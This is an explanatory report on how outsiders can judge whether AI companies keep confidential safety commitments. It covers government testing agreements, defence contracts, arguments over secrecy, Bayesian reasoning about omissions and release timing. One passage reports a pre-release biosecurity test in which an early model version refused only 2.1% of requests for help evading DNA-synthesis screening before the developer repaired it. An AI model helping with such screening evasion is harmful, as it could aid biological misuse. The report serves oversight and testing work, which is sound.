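# Judging from outside whether AI companies keep confidential safety commitments

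## What have AI companies promised in confidence?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. In late 2026 the term usually covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, xAI and Microsoft, along with several Chinese developers. Their many safety promises include testing models for dangerous abilities, letting governments examine models before release, protecting models from theft and ruling out certain military uses. Some of these promises are public, while others are in agreements that the public has never seen.

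A confidential commitment is an AI company's promise whose existence, parties, terms or performance is not public. This deliberately wide definition includes a promise published in full on a government website if the public cannot see whether the company kept it.

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (some companies say model card), which describes the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Most frontier companies also publish a safety framework. This is a standing policy that names the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and says what the company will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Each company writes both documents itself and can revise its framework when it likes.

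In pre-deployment testing, a government institute or another outside body gets a model before the public does and tests what it can do. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does this work. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 the Associated Press was reporting another name, CAISSI, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

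### What an outsider may not know

Sometimes outsiders do not know that a promise exists. Only promises that have since become public can be cited as examples, so the known cases don't show how many remain secret. In May 2026 CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced testing agreements with three companies and mentioned in passing that its earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated". A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* added that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic now "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Neither NIST nor the spokesperson gave a date for the changes, so outsiders cannot tell from these statements how long the new versions had been in force before anybody mentioned them.

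In other cases, the public knows what was promised but not which companies promised it. The White House announced in August 2026 that it had completed a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models, but declined to say which companies had agreed to take part. Protect Democracy, a US legal advocacy group, complains about that refusal, among other things, in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). Journalists have since identified some of the companies.

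Hidden terms are more common. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of military contracts that the news site obtained by suing the government. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026 has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The public therefore knows that OpenAI and the Department of Defense agreed on something about oversight of the system, but not what the terms are.

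The remaining promises are public, but outsiders can't see whether the companies keep them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a list of voluntary safety practices. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

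The differences matter because each kind of ignorance blocks a different step of reasoning. If outsiders know the terms of a promise but can't see whether the company kept it, they at least know which facts to look for. If they don't know the terms, they may be unable to tell whether the company broke the promise, even when they can see everything it did. If they don't know the promise exists, they won't look for evidence about it.

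### The testing agreements with CAISI

In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from each company before and after public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

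Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the work in more detail. Developers "frequently" hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the models can do, not just what they refuse to do. Staff from across the government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

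The table sets out what NIST's two announcements cover.

| Point | What NIST has published |
|---|---|
| Parties | OpenAI and Anthropic (August 2024, since renegotiated); Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) |
| Purpose | Evaluation of capabilities and security before and after release; joint research |
| Evaluations completed | More than 40 by May 2026, with no breakdown by company or model |
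| Models covered | "Major new models" in 2024, with no definition |
| Length of access before release | Nothing |
| Consequences of a bad result | Nothing beyond a mention of "voluntary product improvements" |
| Remedies if a company withholds a model | Nothing |

NIST's announcements describe the agreements without reproducing them, and none of the five texts appears to have been released. Six days after the May announcement, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's link to it no longer worked. The link later redirected to CAISI's site. The announcement's wording survives, partly because NIST also emailed it as a bulletin, but losing a web page matters when most of what the public knows about an agreement comes from a press release.

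Outsiders would need the unpublished terms to judge whether a company has complied. Suppose a company gives CAISI a new model two days before launch. If the agreement requires access thirty days before launch, the company has broken it. If the agreement requires only access at some point before release, the company has kept it. The published language is consistent with either version. It is also consistent with an agreement that imposes no duty, because NIST wrote that the agreements "enable" government evaluation, not that they require it. Memoranda of understanding often create no legal obligations, and NIST has not said whether these do.

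The figure of 40 evaluations has a similar weakness. It works out at about two a month since the first agreements, but it doesn't show what share of the companies' models were tested. CAISI might have tested every important model from each company once, or a handful of models many times. The figure does show that the agreements led to testing on some scale.

Test results have occasionally become public. In September 2025, NIST (2025) pointed readers to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made after work by CAISI and UK AISI. The posts are decent evidence that the testing changed something, but the parties chose what to disclose, and a company has little reason to write about a finding it ignored. Access to these results has since narrowed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal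 report of June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration implemented a new executive order. In November, the centre was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

### Promises to other governments, to armies and to each other

The UK government, by contrast, has published some of its memoranda with AI companies. Its memorandum with OpenAI is expressly voluntary and not legally binding, and provides that cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. The one with Google DeepMind goes further and includes a promise of "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models for the institute. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research memorandum, covering shared data and joint publications, that adds to testing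 work already under way. The parties and much of the wording are public, but it is less clear how early "priority" access has to come, and there is a dispute over whether British testers got the access they expected.

Commercial defence contracts also contain promises that bear on safety. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Documents that The Intercept obtained show that all four companies agreed to brief the military on their models' performance and to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about dangers their own products might pose. OpenAI says its later agreement, for use on classified networks, bars using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

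These papers also show how easily a partial disclosure can mislead. The government had not yet handed over Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks, where an oversight section like OpenAI's would be expected, so its absence from their released documents does not show that those companies settled for less. Two other papers indicated that the department had asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals of military requests. OpenAI and the department both replied that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. An outsider cannot check that reply without the unredacted contract. The public has depended on press accounts for Google's classified deal of April 2026. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the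 government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to send the European Commission's AI Office its safety framework, a report on the risks of each of its most capable models, and notice of serious incidents. EU law requires officials to protect the confidential information in these filings. The public can read what a signatory has to report and may see a summary of the report itself, but the full version stays with the regulator.

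Companies also make promises to one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced that its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Any information they have shared since is private. Breaches of this agreement would be especially hard to spot, because only competitors could notice that a warning never arrived, and they may not know there was anything to warn about.

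The last kind of commitment is a policy a company sets for itself. A published safety framework usually outlines more detailed rules that the company keeps internal, such as who must approve a release, how long testers get, and which staff can access the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want). Nobody outside the company is a party to these rules, and the company can often change them without telling anyone. Such a rule becomes a promise when the company publicly cites it as a reason for trust, though some would hesitate to call it one before then.

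### The arguments over secrecy

Security is the most straightforward reason for confidentiality. A thorough test of whether a model can break into computer networks produces a record of what worked, which would be useful to an attacker. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, both the process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities and the threshold for which models count as covered are classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A less obvious reason to keep tests private is that a developer who knows the questions in advance can train a model to answer them, which makes the result mean very little.

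Trade secrets are another reason for confidentiality. CAISI has tested models that their makers had not released, and rivals would learn what was coming if those models were named. The government cited both corporate confidentiality and military secrecy when it redacted the contracts that The Intercept received.

Another reason for confidentiality is candour between tester and company. The American arrangements are voluntary, so a company that expects newspapers to report every flaw can hand over less, hand it over later, or stop taking part. Aviation has long accepted a version of this argument. Since 1976 NASA has run a scheme in which pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes, and it removes their names before anyone else sees the reports. But NASA publishes many of the reports, and anyone can read the scheme's rules. Protecting the people who report mistakes doesn't require keeping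 the terms secret.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Morning Dispatch that the public cannot scrutinise the quality or relevance of the benchmarks companies are meeting or failing, because neither the White House framework nor the government's evaluations have been published. Protect Democracy argues for disclosure because, if officials use undisclosed criteria to decide which companies may release their products, nobody can rule out that political donations influence the decisions. The group does not show that donations have done so.

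One objection to secrecy concerns research results more than rules. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argued that open findings benefit later researchers and the wider field. Secrecy can also hinder companies trying to comply. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), firms inside the White House process were "essentially relying on memory" of the framework, which is a poor basis for following any numerical rule.

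Semafor grants that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but suggests that the government has no finished system to hide, because the science of testing these models is too young. If that is right, the government would have less to conceal than critics fear, but companies would also have so little to comply with that their promises would be very hard to break.

The case for secrecy is strong for test questions, attack methods and results on unreleased models, but much weaker for the terms of the commitments. Knowing how many days a tester gets, or what happens if a model fails, would give little help to a hacker or a competitor, and Britain has published at least the outline of such promises online. American officials have made little effort to explain why the terms should be secret. The executive order does not classify the White House framework, but one official, asked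 about it, told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

For now, the people who could compare what the companies promised with what they did mostly work at the companies or in a few government offices. Everyone else can see when a model comes out, what its system card includes and omits, how published policies change, who resigns, and how the model answers customers' questions. What can they tell from this evidence, without seeing the documents, about whether the companies kept their promises?

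## When does an observation count as evidence that a promise was kept or broken?

An observable is anything an outsider can see or measure without the company's cooperation, such as a release date or a gap in a system card. It is evidence of a breach only if it is more likely when the company has broken its promise than when the company has kept it. If it is equally likely in both cases, it tells an outsider nothing about whether the promise was kept, however odd it looks.

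The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the company broke the commitment, divided by its probability if the company kept it. A ratio of 1 gives an outsider no reason to change their opinion, a ratio above 1 is evidence of a breach, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of compliance.

Courts face a similar problem because jurors also judge conduct they did not witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) surveys attempts to analyze trial evidence using probability theory. Most legal scholars do not accept this approach as an account of how trials should work, but it is very good at exposing mistakes. Outsiders judging AI companies are liable to make the same mistakes.

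### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write B for "the company broke the commitment", K for "the company kept it" and E for what the outsider observed. P(B | E) means the probability of a breach given the observation. By the definition of conditional probability, it equals the probability that B and E are both true, divided by the probability of E. The probability that both are true is P(E | B) × P(B), so:

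P(B | E) = P(E | B) × P(B) / P(E)

The same formula holds with K in place of B. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E), which is convenient, because P(E) is hard to estimate. What remains is Bayes' rule in odds form:

P(B | E) / P(K | E) = (P(E | B) / P(E | K)) × (P(B) / P(K))

The odds after the observation equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before it. The probability before the observation is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior.

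Here is an example with invented numbers. An outsider starts with a probability of 0.2 that a company has broken a promise to let a government institute test its new model. The company then publishes a system card that doesn't mention government testing. Suppose a company that broke the promise would leave this out with probability 0.9, and a company that kept it would do so with probability 0.3, perhaps to save space. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the posterior odds are 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The probability that the company broke its promise is therefore 0.75 / (1 + 0.75), or about 0.43.

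Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 such companies, 20 broke the promise, and 18 of those left the testing out of their system cards. The other 80 kept the promise, but 24 of them also left the testing out. So 18 of the 42 companies that left it out, or 43%, broke the promise. The omission more than doubles the probability of a breach from the original 20%, but a company that left the testing out is still more likely to have kept the promise than broken it.

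If the card had described government testing, the outsider would have learned more. A company in breach would include such a description with probability 0.1, and a compliant one with probability 0.7. The description is therefore one seventh as likely from a company in breach, and seeing it would lower the probability of a breach from 0.2 to about 0.03.

If only 30% of compliant companies would leave the testing out, it doesn't follow that this one has a 70% chance of being in breach. That inference is a common mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example, in which a defendant's blood matches a stain and 5% of unconnected people would match by chance. If the defendant had a 1% probability of being the source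 beforehand, the match raises it to about 17%, whereas the fallacy would put it at 95%.

Looking at only one half of the ratio is just as bad. A British jury convicted Barry George of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando, and the key evidence was a single particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket. The jurors heard that an innocent man was unlikely to have such a particle on him, but not how likely it was if George had fired the gun. An expert later put both probabilities at 1 in 100, which made the particle worthless as evidence, and George won his appeal in 2007. The expert's comparison was muddled, though, because he kept changing the two hypotheses.

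Anyone who suspects an AI company therefore needs to state both hypotheses and stick to them. For any awkward fact, the company's defenders can invent an innocent story that predicts it perfectly, such as "the company complied, and a lawyer cut the paragraph an hour before publication". The likelihood ratio between a broken promise and that story is about 1. But a story made up to fit the evidence usually deserves a low prior.

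### Where the prior comes from

A natural starting point for a prior is the base rate, or how often AI companies break confidential commitments in general. Nobody outside the companies knows this rate, because the only known breaches are those somebody leaked or discovered, and compliance with a secret promise rarely makes news. Some legal scholars similarly object to the whole method because they think the numbers people put into it are arbitrary.

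One answer is to try a range of priors and see how much the conclusion moves.

| Prior probability of a breach | Posterior if the likelihood ratio is 3 | Posterior if it is 10 | Posterior if it is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Strong evidence can lead people with very different priors to the same conclusion. In a 1983 Minnesota paternity case, only one unrelated man in 1,121 would have had the right genes to be the father, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that the probability of paternity exceeds 0.9 for any prior above roughly 0.008. An omission with a likelihood ratio of 3 is too weak to settle such a disagreement. Someone who trusts the company and someone who doesn't can read the same system card, reason correctly, and end up with probabilities of 0.14 and 0.75.

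### When the terms are secret

When the terms of a commitment are secret, evidence of what an AI company did may not show whether it broke a promise. Forensic scientists make a similar distinction between where a trace came from, what somebody did, and whether that person is guilty. For example, a DNA match can show that the blood at a crime scene came from the suspect without showing that the suspect committed the crime.

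The way through is to list the possible terms, judge the case under each, and average the verdicts according to how probable each set of terms is. Take another invented example. A company releases a model 10 days after government testers got access to it. Outsiders think there is a probability of 0.4 that the agreement requires access at least 14 days before release, and 0.6 that it provides for access of up to 30 days, with no minimum. Under the 14-day minimum, the release is certainly a breach. Under the other version, it certainly isn't. So the probability of a breach is:

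(1 × 0.4) + (0 × 0.6) = 0.4

More information about the release, even the exact minute the testers logged in, would leave the probability at 0.4, because all the remaining doubt is about the document. A reliable leak of the relevant clause would resolve that doubt.

The release is itself evidence about the terms, because companies that mostly keep their promises release early more often when early release is allowed. Suppose that before the release, outsiders put the probability of a 14-day minimum at 0.4 and the probability of no such minimum at 0.6. Suppose also that a company with the minimum would release around day 10 with probability 0.1, and a company without it would do so with probability 0.3. Multiplying gives 0.04 for a release with the minimum and 0.18 for a release without it. The probability that the minimum applied, and so that the company broke it, is then 0.04 / 0.22, or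 about 0.18. It stays at 0.4 only if companies would release around day 10 equally often under either agreement, which assumes that they ignore minimum periods. Much of the disagreement between a company's critics and its defenders depends on this assumption, which they seldom state.

The list of possible terms also has to be complete. Leaving out the possibility that an agreement imposes no duty, for instance, makes a breach look more likely than it is. The agreements with CAISI may be of this kind. If outsiders gave that possibility a probability of 0.2 and reduced the other two in proportion, the simple average would fall from 0.4 to 0.32.

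Some observations lead to the same verdict whatever the document says. A release on day 20 would satisfy both versions in the example. A release with no government access would break the 14-day minimum, and probably the looser version too. Observations like these are the most useful to outsiders who can't see the terms.

### Signals with a common cause

One weak signal is rarely conclusive, so evaluators would naturally collect several. If the signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defendant whose hair colour and DNA both match, with likelihood ratios of 40 and 200. Together, the two matches turn prior odds of 1 to 1,000 into odds of 8 to 1 in favour of guilt.

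Independence here means that, once you know whether the defendant is guilty, learning about the hair doesn't change what you expect of the DNA. Two trials went wrong because people assumed independence without checking it. In Los Angeles in 1964, witnesses to a robbery described features that matched a couple named Collins, including a man's beard and moustache, a woman's blonde hair and ponytail, and a yellow convertible. A mathematician testifying for the prosecution multiplied the supposed frequencies of all the features and got 1 in 12 million. But men with beards often have moustaches, and the frequencies had no reliable basis. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

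The other trial was of Sally Clark, a British mother who lost two infant sons. A paediatrician put the chance of one cot death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring assumes the deaths were independent, but genes or surroundings that raise the risk for one child probably raise it for a sibling too. A jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court eventually overturned the verdict.

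Suppose that an AI company's system card, its launch announcement and an interview with its chief executive all leave out government testing. If an outsider gives each omission a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiplies them, the combined ratio is 27. This raises the odds of a breach from 0.25 to 6.75, and the probability from 0.2 to 0.87. But if one legal department approved all three texts, the outsider has counted a single decision to stay silent three times.

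An evaluator should ask how much each new signal adds once the earlier ones are known. Suppose that, after the silent system card, the announcement would also be silent with probability 0.95 if the company broke the promise and 0.90 if it kept it. The second ratio is then about 1.06, and the probability of a breach rises only from 0.43 to 0.44. Similarly, if two security cameras point at the same spot and one films a passer-by who resembles the suspect, the other will too, so the second recording adds little evidence.

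Five news articles may all rest on one anonymous official, so they can amount to a single piece of evidence. Signals from different people with different motives are stronger evidence, though they can still share a cause. For example, a dispute over the launch date could lead to both a resignation and an omission from a system card.

People who look for signs of a breach also tend to report suspicious findings and forget the rest, but the unremarkable findings belong in the calculation too. If an outsider checks six independent things and finds one with a likelihood ratio of 3, which favours a breach, and five with a ratio of 0.9, which slightly favours compliance, the combined ratio is about 1.8. The probability of a breach is then 0.31, instead of the 0.43 that the suspicious finding alone would give.

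### Promises that cost nothing to repeat

Companies also send signals deliberately. A typical one is a statement that the company honours all its agreements with governments. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on higher education as a signal helps in judging such a statement as evidence. In his account, as Milgrom (1981) summarises it in *Good News and Bad News*, talented workers get more education to show employers their talent. The signal works because a degree is harder to get for people with less talent. If a degree took everyone the same effort, people with less talent would have just as much reason to get one, and employers could learn little from it.

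An action is therefore good evidence that a company kept its promise only if the same action would be riskier or more expensive for a company that broke it. A reassuring blog post has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a company in breach can publish the same words just as easily and has at least as much reason to. A detailed safety report may cost millions, but a rich company in breach can afford it as easily as a rich company that complied. Allowing testers to contradict the company in public is better evidence, because the risk falls mainly on companies that are lying. The same is true when an executive signs a statement under a law that punishes false ones.

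Warranties are a related device. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers sellers who cannot prove the quality of their goods but can promise compensation if something visible goes wrong. For example, a lawyer who can't demonstrate skill can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. With a full warranty, the buyer no longer needs to worry about quality. A rational buyer suspects that a seller who offers less is hiding something.

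Grossman contrasts his model with one of Spence's later models, in which buyers need to know how warranties and quality are related across many sellers. Grossman's buyers face a single seller and have no experience to draw on, which is closer to the position of someone judging one of a handful of AI companies on a promise nobody has tested before.

An AI company could in principle offer something similar, such as a large payment to charity if an independent inspector finds that it missed a testing deadline. But a warranty depends on an event that both sides can see afterwards, such as a car breaking down. If the deadline and the testing dates are both secret, the public can't tell that the payment is due, so the offer costs a company that misses the deadline very little.

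### Why silence can be bad news

So far, an omission has been weak evidence. Grossman and Milgrom each made a well-known argument in 1981 that it should be very strong evidence, because companies with good news would have disclosed it.

Grossman imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or say something vague, but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so, to get the best price. Buyers who see an unlabelled box can therefore rule out 100. That gives a seller with 99 apples a reason to say so, since buyers would otherwise group the box with worse ones. The same reasoning applies to 98, then to 97, and so on down. Only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain by speaking, so buyers treat an unlabelled box as empty. By the same logic, they take "at least six apples"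 to mean exactly six.

Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman whose commission rises with sales and who may conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is bad. The salesman then does best to disclose everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

By this argument, an AI company that gave a government institute 30 days with its model will say so. Readers will then assume that a company that says nothing gave fewer than 30, so a company that gave 20 days will disclose that too. Soon only the companies that gave no access are silent. In the first example, this would mean that compliant companies almost never leave government testing out of a system card. If the probability of omission after compliance were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the likelihood ratio would be 90 and the probability of a breach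 would rise from 0.2 to 0.96.

The argument works only if the company has the information, readers know that it does, disclosure costs nothing, lying is impossible or easy to catch, and readers notice what is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that the basic model in effect lets the buyer verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", but nobody outside an AI company can verify such a statement from the company.

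Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts out of many. The salesman then reports only the most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the missing facts are no better than the worst of those reported. A system card is a little like this, because readers have limited patience and a company that met a modest testing obligation may prefer to use the space to report a record score.

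Another condition fails when a company may have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager sometimes has no information, and investors can't tell when this is so. A manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. An AI company may likewise be silent about a government evaluation because the institute never asked for the model or never sent back its findings.

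### How people treat silence in practice

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. People played a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. According to the theory, senders should end up disclosing nearly everything, because receivers should assume the worst about anything hidden.

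The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the omissions. Jin and colleagues also asked senders how they expected receivers to react. The senders' predictions were accurate on average and closely tied to what they chose to hide, so they seem to have hidden bad news because they correctly expected to get away with it.

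Suppose a sender holds a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants the receiver to guess high, while the receiver wants to guess correctly. If senders reveal 3, 4 and 5 but hide 1 and 2, the hidden numbers average 1.5. A receiver who ignores the sender's motives will guess 3, the average of all five numbers, which is twice what the guess should be and rewards the senders who hid their numbers.

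The players were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback. People who read system cards are in a similar position, because they almost never find out what lay behind an omission and so have little chance to learn. Still, players in a laboratory may differ from the journalists and campaigners who follow AI companies, some of whom do work that makes them suspicious. The experiment is a good reason to take silence seriously when a company was free to speak, but it doesn't support assuming the worst about a company that had to keep quiet.

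### When a compliant company may not speak

The apple seller can always print a label, but a company with a confidential agreement may have promised not to mention the testing. In that case, a company that kept every promise will be silent, and so will a company that skipped the testing and has nothing to mention. If both are silent with probability 1, the likelihood ratio is 1, and silence is not evidence that the promise to test was kept or broken.

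Outsiders usually don't know whether such a ban exists, so they again have to average over both cases. The table extends the first example with a chance that the agreement forbids any mention of testing. It assumes that a company under such a ban always stays silent, and that the ban is equally likely whether or not the company let the institute test the model.

| Probability of a ban on speaking | Omission after a breach | Omission after compliance | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a breach |
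|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.1 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Even a 50% chance of a ban removes most of the evidence that the omission seemed to provide. The ratio could also drop below 1, because a company careless enough to skip the testing might also be careless about secrecy, or might falsely claim to have passed. If such a company stayed silent with probability 0.9 and a compliant company always stayed silent, silence would be slight evidence of compliance.

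Critics can fairly reply that a company forbidden to describe the testing may still be free to say that a confidentiality clause prevents it. If so, the disclosure argument applies to the clause itself, and readers can ask why the company didn't mention it. Some companies may also have asked for the secrecy themselves, which would make it a poor excuse. The reply is weaker when the government wanted the secrecy, or when the agreement's existence is also secret.

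While CAISI's public reports are on hold, the absence of a report on a particular model is also almost no evidence of whether the company handed the model over for testing.

The reasoning reverses where the law requires a company to report serious incidents and heavily penalizes hiding them. In that case, the absence of a report is mildly good news. Anyone interpreting a company's silence therefore first needs to know who is allowed to disclose information and who is required to.

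### The cost of being wrong

Once an outsider has estimated the probability that a company broke its commitment, whether to accuse the company publicly depends on how much harm would come from missing a real breach and how much from accusing a company that kept its word.

Call the cost of a false accusation F, the cost of a missed breach M, and the probability of a breach p. Accusing the company has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the accusation is false with probability 1 − p. Staying quiet has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is the cheaper choice when:

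p / (1 − p) > F / M

The odds of a breach must therefore exceed the ratio of the harm from wrongly finding a breach to the harm from missing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same inequality to trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 0.9. In a civil case where both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5.

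The harm from misjudging an AI company is hard to measure, but it is possible to say who suffers it. A missed breach may leave the public using a model that nobody outside the company has examined, and other companies learn that they can ignore their promises. A false accusation harms a company that did what it said, and companies that expect the same headlines either way have less reason to comply. Where testing is voluntary, an unjustly accused company can withdraw from it. Critics who turn out to be wrong will also find it harder to be heard next time.

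The next table shows how strong the evidence would have to be for someone who starts, as before, with a prior of 0.2.

| Cost of a false accusation relative to a missed breach | Probability of a breach needed | Likelihood ratio needed from a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 4 |
| Three times as high | 0.75 | 12 |
| Nine times as high | 0.9 | 36 |

The silent system card's ratio of 3 is too low for even the lowest of these tests. Three fully independent signals of the same strength would give 27, which is enough for the middle row but not the last. Some people will think a nine-to-one ratio is far too lenient for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, especially if the untested model could be dangerous. They may be right, but they should say what ratio they would accept, because lowering the threshold to catch more breaches also means accusing more companies that complied.

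A high probability may not be enough, either. Philosophers have long puzzled over trials in which statistics alone make guilt very likely and a conviction still seems wrong. If a reliable survey showed that 95% of AI companies miss their testing deadlines, the probability of a missed deadline would exceed the 0.9 threshold for every company before anyone had looked at what a particular one did. Most people would think it unfair to accuse a named company on that basis, and the accusation would be false for one company in twenty. A sensible critic would want both a high probability and substantial evidence about the company itself.

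Instead of accusing a company, an outsider can write to ask whether testers had the model before release. Asking does very little harm to an innocent company, so it is justified at a much lower probability of a broken promise than an accusation is. It may also produce better evidence than the original omission. A company that is free to answer and has a good answer has every reason to give it, and a refusal to answer a direct question is harder to explain by lack of space.

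## What does the timing of a release reveal?

Customers can see when a model goes on sale, even if the company keeps its testing agreement secret, so the release date is often the most reliable fact an outsider has. Together with two other dates, it sets an upper limit on how long anyone could have tested the model. If that limit is shorter than the testing time the company promised, the company must have broken its promise.

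### From three dates to a maximum

Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints. Before launch, the company picks one, adjusts it and adds safeguards. Let C be the earliest date the final version could have existed, A the date testers say they got access, and R the release date.

- R − C is the longest that anyone can have tested the final version before release.
- R − A is the longest that those testers can have worked on any version before release.

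Both are upper bounds on the time spent testing, because testers may start late, finish early or spend a week waiting for a reply. The outsider then compares them with the number of days the company promised or, if the company promised specific tests instead, with the time those tests need.

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and SecureBio, an outside tester, has published unusually full dates for it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) describes testing whether the model could help someone misuse biology. One test used requests for help evading the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas previous pre-release models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an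 updated version that refused every request.

| Starting point | Days until release | What the interval limits |
|---|---|---|
| First access, 26 October | 22 | SecureBio's time with any version |
| Preliminary findings, 30 October | 18 | Anyone's time with the repaired version |
| Launch settings received, 6 November | 11 | SecureBio's time with the settings meant for launch |
| Final report, 13 November | 4 | OpenAI's time to act on the final report |

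The 18-day figure assumes that OpenAI made the repair in response to the findings and did not already have it.

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI promised SecureBio a minimum period. If it had promised 14 days with "the model", it would have kept the promise if the count began at first access, but broken it if the count began when SecureBio got the launch settings. An outsider who had every date in the table would still need to know how the agreement defined "the model" to judge whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

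The dates also suggest how long tests take. SecureBio had preliminary findings in 4 days, but the full round of testing, repair and retesting took 18 days. More computers can shorten an automated test by running many questions at once, but a retest still has to wait for the repair, and a study in which human volunteers work for several weeks still takes several weeks. Intervals are therefore most informative about promises that involve repairs or human volunteers.

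### Why a short interval proves more than a long one

If an agreement guarantees testers 14 days of access before release, evidence that at most 11 days were available proves a breach. If 40 days were available, the company may have kept its word, or it may have delayed the release for an advertising campaign and never given the testers a login. The longer interval rules out a breach caused by too little time, so it slightly favours compliance, but it doesn't show that anyone tested the model.

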